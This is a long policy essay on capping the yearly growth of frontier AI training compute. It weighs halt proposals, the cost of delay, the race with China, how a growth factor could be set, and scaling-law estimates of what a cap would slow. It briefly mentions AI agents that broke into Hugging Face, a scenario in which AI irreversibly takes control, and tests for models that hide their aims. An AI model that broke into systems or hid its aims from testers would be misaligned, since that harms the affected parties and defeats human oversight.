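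Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives another reason to doubt a long halt. In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, he argues that countries could probably rely on compute limits for a few years, but that a halt lasting decades would also require them to police research in one another's territory. The surveillance needed would be frightening in itself. He prefers requiring developers to meet safety standards at every stage, with a realistic way of meeting them. Carlsmith defends restraint in general, and his approach conflicts with a fixed schedule almost as much as with a permanent ban.

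His figures on algorithms do support steady growth. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leading developers stopped, a hidden project with 1% of their compute could catch up in about four and a half years. If their legal runs instead grew by 58% a year, the same project would need about eight years, assuming it added no chips and the legal developers made no algorithmic progress. A supporter of a halt would object that the growing legal runs are themselves the danger.

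### The benefits lost by waiting

Opponents of any limit point to the people who would miss out on better medicine and greater wealth. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend life, everyone who dies during the delay loses that chance. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most, starting when developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the best length of delay depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk.

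A simplified version of the calculation compares the chance of dying during a year's wait with the fall in AI risk over that year. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of death at 0.75%, while Bostrom uses 2.5%. If superintelligence built today had a 50% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end death, a year's delay would have to reduce that risk by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile on Carlsmith's figure, or 1.3 on Bostrom's. Carlsmith also considers the survival of civilization, which he thinks faces a risk of about 0.1% a year from other causes. He concludes that a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would justify waiting, and expects safety research to achieve this for at least a few years.

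The argument from lost benefits is therefore strong against a long halt but weaker against a short delay. Its force against a growth cap depends on whether safety improves during the delay, which the cap does nothing to ensure. Aguirre accepts that slower cures are "a real cost" of his own much stricter plan. He replies that narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits, and that almost everyone could still enjoy the rest later if developers waited until superintelligence was safe. That last claim overlooks the people who would die before then, who are the main concern of Bostrom's analysis.

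### The race with China

The U.S. administration mostly opposes a slowdown because it wants to stay ahead of China. The day after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that he said would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The United States and China had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI* quotes him asking why he would want to do anything with China when the United States was leading.

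Trump's position hardened in November. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). The next day he warned that building data centers more slowly would hurt the American lead, and threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that built them abroad (Gulf News, *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*). But in June, the White House had itself pushed for limits on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*).

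Carlsmith questions the assumption that each country must race whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. If it is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you might reasonably prefer to hold back too. An agreement could then last because neither side would want to break it. But Carlsmith notes that this reasoning fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger, and Trump's remarks suggest he doesn't.

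A growth cap would still help the country that was behind. The limit applies to the size of a training run, so a country below it could scale up its runs faster than the leader until it caught up. If China's largest run were a tenth of the limit and grew fivefold a year, it would take two and a half years to reach a limit that doubled annually, and less than a year and a half to reach a fixed one.

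The administration already restricts compute growth in China, but not in the United States. In November it issued rules to limit China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Supporters of a growth cap could argue that such controls protect the American lead and leave more time to slow down safely. Without China's agreement, that time would still be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

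### Distrust of central control

David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology council, thinks companies that fear their own models should slow down. In posts quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and do so without waiting for Washington. If they refused, he would take their call for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

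Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wants each company to decide for itself. He argued in September that developers already have good reason to make their models safe, because customers won't use agents that disobey them and companies face liability for any harm. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. He also urged companies to use most of their compute to serve people instead of racing towards RSI, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. AI Futures Project proposed something similar, but Zuckerberg would leave it voluntary.

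Customers can punish a company for selling an unreliable agent, but not for an experiment they never hear about. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a product that anyone had bought. A voluntary approach also works only if every major developer takes part. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that one company's refusal can defeat a coordinated slowdown, using Meta as the example. This is a reason to doubt voluntary pacing, but it also supports a law that binds every developer.

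Carlsmith is fairly comfortable with such a law within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them. He worries much more about an international body, because no neutral party exists to run it and its members might combine AI development into a single project. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring in their agreement, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

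A growth cap would require less central control than a halt or an international licensing system. Carlsmith expects countries to resist showing international inspectors the details of their models, because the inspectors might pass secrets to a rival. Inspectors enforcing a growth cap would mainly need to know how much computation each developer had used, though a company or government that distrusted them would still find the search for hidden runs intrusive.

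### Growth may slow without a rule

Some people who accept the risks may think a cap unnecessary because economics will slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI bases its forecast on lead time, the period between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. Larger projects depend on things that take longer to build:

| What the developer needs | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
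| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Because investors expand their investments in steps, longer lead times slow the growth of a developer's total compute.

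Training runs could grow faster than that for a while if developers gave them a larger share of their chips. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as at OpenAI, training runs can grow fivefold only if their share of it multiplies by about 2.3 each year. A developer that started at 10% would need 23% after one year and 52% after two, and would run out of chips before the end of the third. Epoch AI thought this could continue for one or two years. It based the forecast on spending up to mid-2025, so the extra growth should end in 2026 or 2027.

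Meta was still scaling quickly in July 2026, when its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said its next model was using about ten times the compute of the one it had released in April. At the same meeting, Zuckerberg admitted that AI agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Meta started behind the leading developers, so its tenfold increase doesn't prove that the largest runs were growing as fast.

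If training runs slowed to the growth rate of total compute, a cap with g at 2.2 or above would have no effect, while a cap of 1.58 would still hold developers back. Supporters of a loose cap could defend it as insurance against faster growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years, and a government crash program or construction robots could speed up other projects. Growth could then accelerate just as AI became more capable, as it does in the scenario behind Plan A. Until that happened, a loose cap would require little of developers beyond reporting their compute.

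## How the permitted factor could be chosen

Advocates of growth caps have given few reasons for preferring one factor to another. Even Nardo's 1.58 came from a private suggestion.

Regulators could base the permitted factor on how fast training compute grew in the past. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) compiles estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Regulators could also base the factor on the growth of hardware, or on how quickly people can test new models and adapt to them. The table compares these options. The factors marked "calculated" come from arithmetic explained below, and nobody has proposed them.

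| Anchor | Factor g | Source | Rationale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49, or about 1.37 on older estimates | Epoch AI | Largest run grows on a flat budget | Moves in spurts and depends on chip prices |
| Moore's law | 1.41 | Sevilla and colleagues | Familiar and fixed | Counts transistors, not FLOP or dollars |
| Growth before 2012 | 1.48 to 1.53 | Sevilla and colleagues | Returns to the pace before the deep learning boom | Rests on 19 to 26 systems |
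| Developers' compute stock | 2.2 | Epoch AI | Training keeps a constant share of chips | One company's spending over one year |
| Half the current trend | 2.2 to 3 (calculated) | Epoch AI | Slows growth by a stated amount | "Half" and "trend" both have several meanings |
| Time to test each step | 1.3 to 5.3 (calculated) | Anthropic's former rule | Testers keep up with new models | Nobody knows how long good tests take |
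| Tolerated risk | None without a risk model | AI Futures Project | Targets the harm itself | No formula links growth to risk |
| Social adaptation | 1.6 to 2.5 (calculated) | *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | Society absorbs one shock before the next | Adaptation has no agreed measure |

### Growth rates from hardware and history

If g matched the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, spending on the largest permitted run would stay level. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Older estimates of 1.37 to 1.39 fall near the bottom of that range.

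*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth will fall to about 1.4-fold a year even without a cap, once developers can no longer increase their budgets. A commenter on the post thought 1.56-fold more likely because chipmakers would also keep expanding production, and got this figure by multiplying 1.3-fold annual growth in production by 1.2-fold annual growth in hardware performance. Under either forecast, a cap based on price-performance would eventually allow roughly the growth that would happen without it.

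Price-performance is awkward to put in a law because it rises unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A regulator could have justified a factor near 1.06 or one near 2, depending on when it measured. Prices also include the seller's profit. Google gets about two and a half times as much rated performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e chips as Nvidia's customers get from the GB300, partly because Google pays closer to the cost of production. If Nvidia cut its prices, a cap tied to price-performance would loosen even if no chip had improved.

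A factor based on Moore's law would not need these revisions, since a doubling every two years always gives 1.41 per year. But Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. A regulator more concerned with electricity could use Koomey's law, which tracks how many operations a computer performs per unit of energy. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* reports that this efficiency doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, which would give annual factors of 1.56 and 1.31.

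The factor could be based on how fast training compute grew before deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off between 2010 and 2012. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, or every 19.6 months if the period runs to 2011. These rates equal annual factors of 1.48 and 1.53. Nardo noted that compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom. Jaime Sevilla, who suggested this figure to Nardo, was the lead author of the historical study, so the figure may have come from that study.

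The figure of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is rounded up from two measured rates, 0.17 and 0.18. The rounding raises ten years' growth from 50-fold or 70-fold to 100-fold. The early data are also sparse. Training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law in that period because researchers had small budgets and bought whatever better computers they could afford, which is no evidence that the same pace would be safe today.

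A cap based on the compute stock would be much looser. Training runs could grow as fast as a developer's supply of chips, but the developer could not keep devoting a larger share of that supply to its biggest run. The usual figure for annual growth in that supply, a factor of 2.2, comes from Epoch AI, which compared OpenAI's compute spending in mid-2024 (about $6 billion) with its spending a year later (about $13 billion). The figure measures spending, so if each dollar also bought 49% more performance, OpenAI's capacity would have more than tripled.

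Other measures of the stock give different rates. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world overall, though Epoch AI expects total chip production to limit them more directly once they hold a larger share of the world's compute. If regulators kept updating the factor to match developers' stock, developers could raise their own limit by buying more chips.

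### Half of which trend?

A government might prefer to announce that it will halve the growth of training compute. With a trend of fivefold growth a year, that could mean at least three different rules:

| What regulators halve | Factor g | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude a year | 2.24 | 56-fold |
| The growth factor | 2.5 | 98-fold |
| The percentage increase, from 400% to 200% | 3 | 243-fold |

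Halving the orders of magnitude best fits the name because it doubles the time needed for any given increase in compute. It may also slow progress in capabilities proportionally. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a proportional relationship between growth in compute and growth in the length of task that AI can complete, although its model rules out runaway progress from software alone.

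Estimates of how fast frontier training compute is growing have changed a great deal. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found in 2018 that it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew nearly twelvefold a year. Sevilla and colleagues' own 2022 study found a doubling time of 9.9 months for the largest models, or 2.3-fold growth a year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) estimated about seven months, or 3.3-fold. A cap that allowed half as many orders of magnitude of growth per year as the estimated trend would have been 3.4-fold in 2018, 1.5-fold in 2022 and 1.8-fold in 2024.

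The trend may change again when training runs stop getting longer. Their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If nothing replaced that growth, the trend would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and half of that, measured in orders of magnitude, would be a factor of 1.9. A law would therefore need to state the permitted factor as a number. If it referred only to "half the trend", the factor could change whenever researchers revised their data.

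### The case for a minimum factor

A cap that grows more slowly than hardware improves leaves a widening gap between the largest legal run and the largest possible one. Suppose the cap stays level while price-performance rises by 49% a year. After ten years, the largest legal run would cost only about 2% of its original price. Many more organizations could afford it, and those able to spend the original price could afford a run about 50 times larger if they broke the rules or the rules ended.

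The commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* who wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law was worried about this compute overhang. They described the current boom as a transition from AI using a small, steady share of the world's computing power to using a large, steady share. AI compute grows at the same rate as computing in general before and after the transition, and faster during it because spending is rising. AI compute should therefore grow at least as fast as hardware does, unless spending falls.

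A cap set exactly at that rate would stop the transition and leave a constant overhang, which someone could exploit to build a model far better than any legal one. The commenter preferred a cap low enough to slow the transition but high enough to close the gap gradually. Another reader pointed out that Nardo's factor already did this, since it doubles the limit every 18 months, while doubling under Moore's law takes 24 months. The commenter agreed, but admitted that AI might one day speed up chip design and manufacturing, which would raise the minimum.

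Moore's law understates the minimum even without such a speed-up, because companies are also buying more chips. If the compute stock grew 2.5-fold a year, like current chip sales, a cap of 1.58 would fall behind it by a factor of 1.6 every year and a factor of ten after five years. To keep the overhang from widening, the permitted factor would now have to be 2.2 to 2.5, or more if developers' capacity is growing faster than their spending. A cap that loose would do little except stop developers from devoting a growing share of their chips to the largest run. A minimum of 1.4 or 1.5 makes sense only after spending levels off.

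Another commenter replied that an overhang might be the lesser problem. Nobody knows how much compute a transformative AI would need, and the amount might not be far above what developers already use. If so, a cap loose enough to prevent an overhang would permit such a system soon. Stopping a few rule-breakers from using idle chips could be easier than working out in a very short time how to make the system safe.

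The commenter's reply is strongest for a short cap under one government. AI Futures Project expects domestic limits to last perhaps a year before China catches up, too little time for much unused compute to build up. An international agreement might last many years, leaving far more hardware available if it collapsed. A high minimum factor is therefore most valuable when governments expect a long cap to end suddenly.

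### Enough time to test each step

Anthropic's safety policy once required the company to evaluate its models again after every fourfold rise in effective compute. The rule governed how often to test. It becomes a growth cap if developers must also finish each round of tests before taking the next fourfold step. If a round takes T months and better algorithms multiply effective compute by a each year, the permitted growth in actual compute is:

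g = 4^(12 ÷ T) ÷ a

With a at 3, a six-month round gives g = 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3, slightly above the current trend. A nine-month round gives 2.1 and a twelve-month round gives 1.3. The result therefore depends heavily on how long the tests take, which in turn depends on what testers are looking for. A set of automated questions might take days, while an investigation of whether a model is hiding its aims could take far longer. The fourfold step was also a judgment, and a new ability could appear within one step.

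Amodei's proposals of November 2026 use events and waiting periods instead of a compute multiple. According to Mynavi News, he would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using the model internally and when it releases the model to the public. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also give human researchers time to study each new model.

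That wait is too short to produce a useful growth cap. Even if testers needed the full 90 days for each fourfold step, the formula would let compute grow about 90-fold a year. Pachocki's perplexity limit would work more like a growth cap with g set to 1 until researchers reached his monitoring milestone.

### A tolerated level of risk

Regulators could start from the level of risk they are willing to accept. AI Futures Project describes a system in which several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the risk that a company will create over a set period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to stay below a threshold.

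In the project's example, the threshold is roughly 1% a month for each company, and three companies are at the frontier. The example covers the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The assessors think the United States could cut that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

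The 1% follows if the companies' risks are independent and the period lasts 18 months. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and humanity has to get through all of them. If r is the risk in each one, then:

(1 − r)^54 = 0.60

The solution is r = 0.94%. At full speed, with a survival chance of 25%, the same calculation gives 2.5%, so each company would have to cut its average monthly risk by more than half.

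The answer changes if the rule slows development, as it is meant to. Suppose the period lasts a year longer, which is about as much time as AI Futures Project thinks the United States can spare. That makes 90 company-months, and a 1% risk in each adds up to a 60% chance of disaster. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly threshold of just under 0.6%. A limit on monthly risk therefore needs a time limit as well, or regulators could accept far more danger than they intended.

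Even the lower threshold is far higher than those in other industries. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the FAA's limit, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. AI Futures Project acknowledges the comparison but thinks even 1% could be extremely hard to achieve.

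Regulators would need to know how monthly risk changes with the speed of AI progress to turn the threshold into a growth factor, and no one has measured that relationship. Halving the speed makes the dangerous period last twice as long, so if monthly risk also halves, the total risk stays the same. Slower growth reduces the total only if monthly risk falls by a larger proportion than speed, for instance because researchers use the extra time to make models safer.

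AI Futures Project would regulate risk directly, which it considers the best approach if assessors judge risk well. Companies could then choose safer algorithms even if they needed ten times as much compute. A growth cap would discourage this because the safer model would use more of the company's allowance.

The difficulty with a risk threshold is estimating the risk. The evaluators at METR published a report on the risks at frontier companies without giving numerical probabilities. Companies would press assessors for favorable figures, and a hostile government could use biased ones to punish a company it disliked. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that Pachocki's perplexity limit could be gamed, but less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case. The same reasoning favors a FLOP limit over a risk threshold.

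### How fast society adapts

Nardo estimates that the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock like ChatGPT. If one such shock corresponds to one early GPT generation, or roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, then compute could grow a hundredfold every five to ten years. Over ten years, that is an annual factor of 100^(1/10), or 1.58, which is Nardo's own factor. Over five years, it is 2.5.

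Better algorithms change this calculation. If they multiply effective compute threefold each year, a cap of 1.58 lets effective compute grow a hundredfold about every three years. A company can also cause a new shock by putting a familiar model into a more convenient product, and no limit on training can prevent that.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as going faster when security and resilience are adequate and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. That would require a factor that regulators can change. Leicht also warns that nobody yet knows how to implement the idea, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first. Regulators could watch signs such as how quickly companies fix security flaws or how many workers find new jobs, but someone would still have to decide how much growth each sign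 justified.

### One baseline or many

The growth factor has no effect until regulators choose a starting level. They could set a single limit for everyone, based on the largest run in the world, or give each company a limit based on its own largest run. A single limit would let smaller companies catch up with the leader. Under separate limits, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay at a tenth indefinitely. A new company would have no earlier run to multiply, so it would need a minimum allowance.

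Separate limits also give companies a strong incentive to scale up before the start date. A company that trained a model ten times larger than its previous one just before that date would have ten times the allowance in every later year. With g at 1.58, that run would equal five years of permitted growth. Under a single limit, rivals would get the same higher allowance, so a company would gain less by rushing.

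Regulators could remove the incentive by choosing a date in the past, as Nardo did, but the limit would then be below the compute used to train some existing models. A date only a few months before the announcement would be less disruptive and would still exclude most runs started in response to it, although companies that expected the rule could have acted earlier.

Setting a recent baseline requires compute figures that developers rarely publish. Scharre noted in March 2024 that some leading labs had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, which leaves out any large model that a company keeps for internal use. Figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 are missing, so the largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025.

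Regulators could ask companies how much compute their training runs used, but the answers might depend on how the rule sets the limit. If each company's limit were based on its own past runs, it would have a reason to overstate those runs and then understate later ones. Inspectors would need the original records of chips and running times to check either claim.

### Two limits for 2030

Suppose one regulator uses the largest published estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the baseline for the start of 2027. Another assumes that the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, which gives a baseline of 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The next table shows the limit each would set for the start of 2030.

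| Factor g | Limit from the published baseline | Limit from the projected baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (Moore's law) | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 1.49 (price-performance) | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 1.58 (Nardo) | 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2.2 (compute stock) | 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^28 FLOP |

A cautious regulator could defend the published baseline because it relies on evidence, and a factor of 1.49 because it lets chips improve without higher spending. A regulator who did not want to outlaw current practice could defend the projected baseline and a factor of 2.2. The second limit is 36 times the first. The baseline accounts for a factor of 11 and the growth rate for about 3. The difference in growth rates would take six years to matter as much as the difference in baselines.

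Both regulators risk a serious mistake. If the projection is right, the cautious rule would forbid any new run as large as the existing ones until early 2033. If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the start of 2027, the looser rule would not restrict anyone until almost 2030, even if developers resumed fivefold growth in 2027.

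## How much a cap would slow capability growth

The two limits for 2030 differ by a factor of 36, but capability does not increase in proportion to training compute. How much a cap delays AI depends on how much extra compute improves models and how far better algorithms can replace it. Researchers have measured the effect of compute fairly well, but they disagree about algorithms, especially about whether anyone could keep improving them under a cap.

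### What extra compute buys

A language model's loss is the same thing as the log-perplexity that Pachocki wants to limit, so a lower loss means better predictions. The best-known scaling law for loss comes from the 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives it as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the added loss from having limited parameters and limited data. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

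Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed amount has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best choice makes N grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents are both close to a half, so parameters and data should each grow roughly with the square root of compute. For a developer that follows this rule, loss depends on compute alone. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

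L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

The table applies it to five training runs. Avoidable loss is the part above 1.7.

| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.204 | 1.904 | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0.049 | 1.749 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. Each successive increase lowers the loss by less, because less avoidable loss remains. Moving from the lower of the two regulators' 2030 limits to the higher reduces the loss from about 1.76 to 1.74.

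The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fit of the formula disagreed with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods. The fit's error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the Chinchilla team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants added bias. A refit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives an exponent of 0.178 instead of 0.155, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the avoidable loss.

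### From loss to abilities

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude from these shrinking returns that heavy spending will eventually bring little advantage. They compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. With their numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers peaks after a little over three years and then narrows. By the same reasoning, a growth cap would reduce developers' capability less and less over time.

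But a small fall in loss can greatly improve what a model can do. As loss falls, test scores tend to barely move at first, then climb steeply, then level off near the top. Small improvements matter even more on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the whole task. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99% per step raises its completion rate to 61%.

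For this reason, forecasters often prefer METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Unlike the loss, it shows no clear sign of shrinking returns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Among Llama models trained with the same methods, each tenfold increase in compute added roughly 0.39 points on this scale. Frontier models' scores rose by 0.55 points a year. The score also predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation. Together, these results imply that ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about four times as long.

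### Adding better algorithms

Better algorithms add to effective compute, whose growth in orders of magnitude is a sum:

growth in effective compute = log10(g) + log10(a)

The growth factor of training compute, with or without a cap, is g, and a is again the yearly gain in efficiency. If g is 4.5, the middle of the range that many writers quote, and a is 3, effective compute grows by 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13 orders of magnitude a year. If a cap holds g to 1.58, effective compute grows by 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68 orders of magnitude a year. The cap removes 70% of the growth in training compute but only 40% of the growth in effective compute.

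The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 from METR's time horizons, and Ho and colleagues get about 6 from their capability scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, Amodei guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on 10, but warned that his answer might change from day to day.

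| Source | Annual gain | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | METR's time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Combined benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | Ho's judgment, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | | Cheapest model to reach each level |

The ranges are wide because developers publish little about compute, especially for post-training. With few models to compare, one pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, fivefold a month, efficiency would improve about 244-million-fold in a year.

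MIRI's figure probably overstates how much a developer at the limit of a cap could gain from better methods. It measures how little compute a developer needs to match an existing capability. One way to match it is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but as Ho notes, it doesn't let a developer use the same compute to go beyond the best existing model.

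Some of the measured efficiency gain may come from larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models one at a time and found that most had helped little. The large gains came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. When the results are extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the study could explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

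If that is right, a cap on training compute also slows efficiency growth, because developers can't get the gains that appear only at larger scale. The experiments are weak evidence for this, since the largest model had 29 million parameters and the study extrapolates over several orders of magnitude of compute. The study also didn't test improvements in training data, which Ho suspects are a major source of recent progress. He points out that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

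### Why time horizon might track compute

Whitfill and colleagues go further and tie all progress in algorithms to compute. They start by assuming that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute. If A is the efficiency multiplier and C is training compute, then:

Y = F(A × C)

Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. It follows that:

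growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

They then need a rule for how fast algorithms improve. They borrow one from economics, in which new ideas come from research effort and get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Here, the research effort is E, the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, which gives:

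growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If experiments grow faster than this balance requires, algorithms speed up until they catch up, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate takes months. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the two growth equations combine into one:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

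The terms multiplying the growth of R&D compute are constants, so halving that growth halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly steady rates.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a constant ε should produce straight lines with the same slope in both families. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906. The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same data, so the largest had too little data for its size. They then used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the smallest amount of compute that could have produced each model's loss. With those figures,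 the R² rose to 0.949.

The slope gives an ε of about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Ho and colleagues' results implied a factor of four, which is reasonably close, though both estimates rely on Llama models. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence limited. They inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and METR's tasks were used directly only for Llama, with less care than usual.

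More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can show that larger runs lengthen the time horizon, but not that algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute. The argument assumes this second claim, which makes a large difference to what a cap would achieve.

### What a factor of 1.58 would do

The next table shows how capping growth at 1.58-fold a year would change the doubling time of the time horizon if compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year. It covers two starting trends. In METR's data, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an updated METR figure of 131 days, a little over four months, for the trend since 2023.

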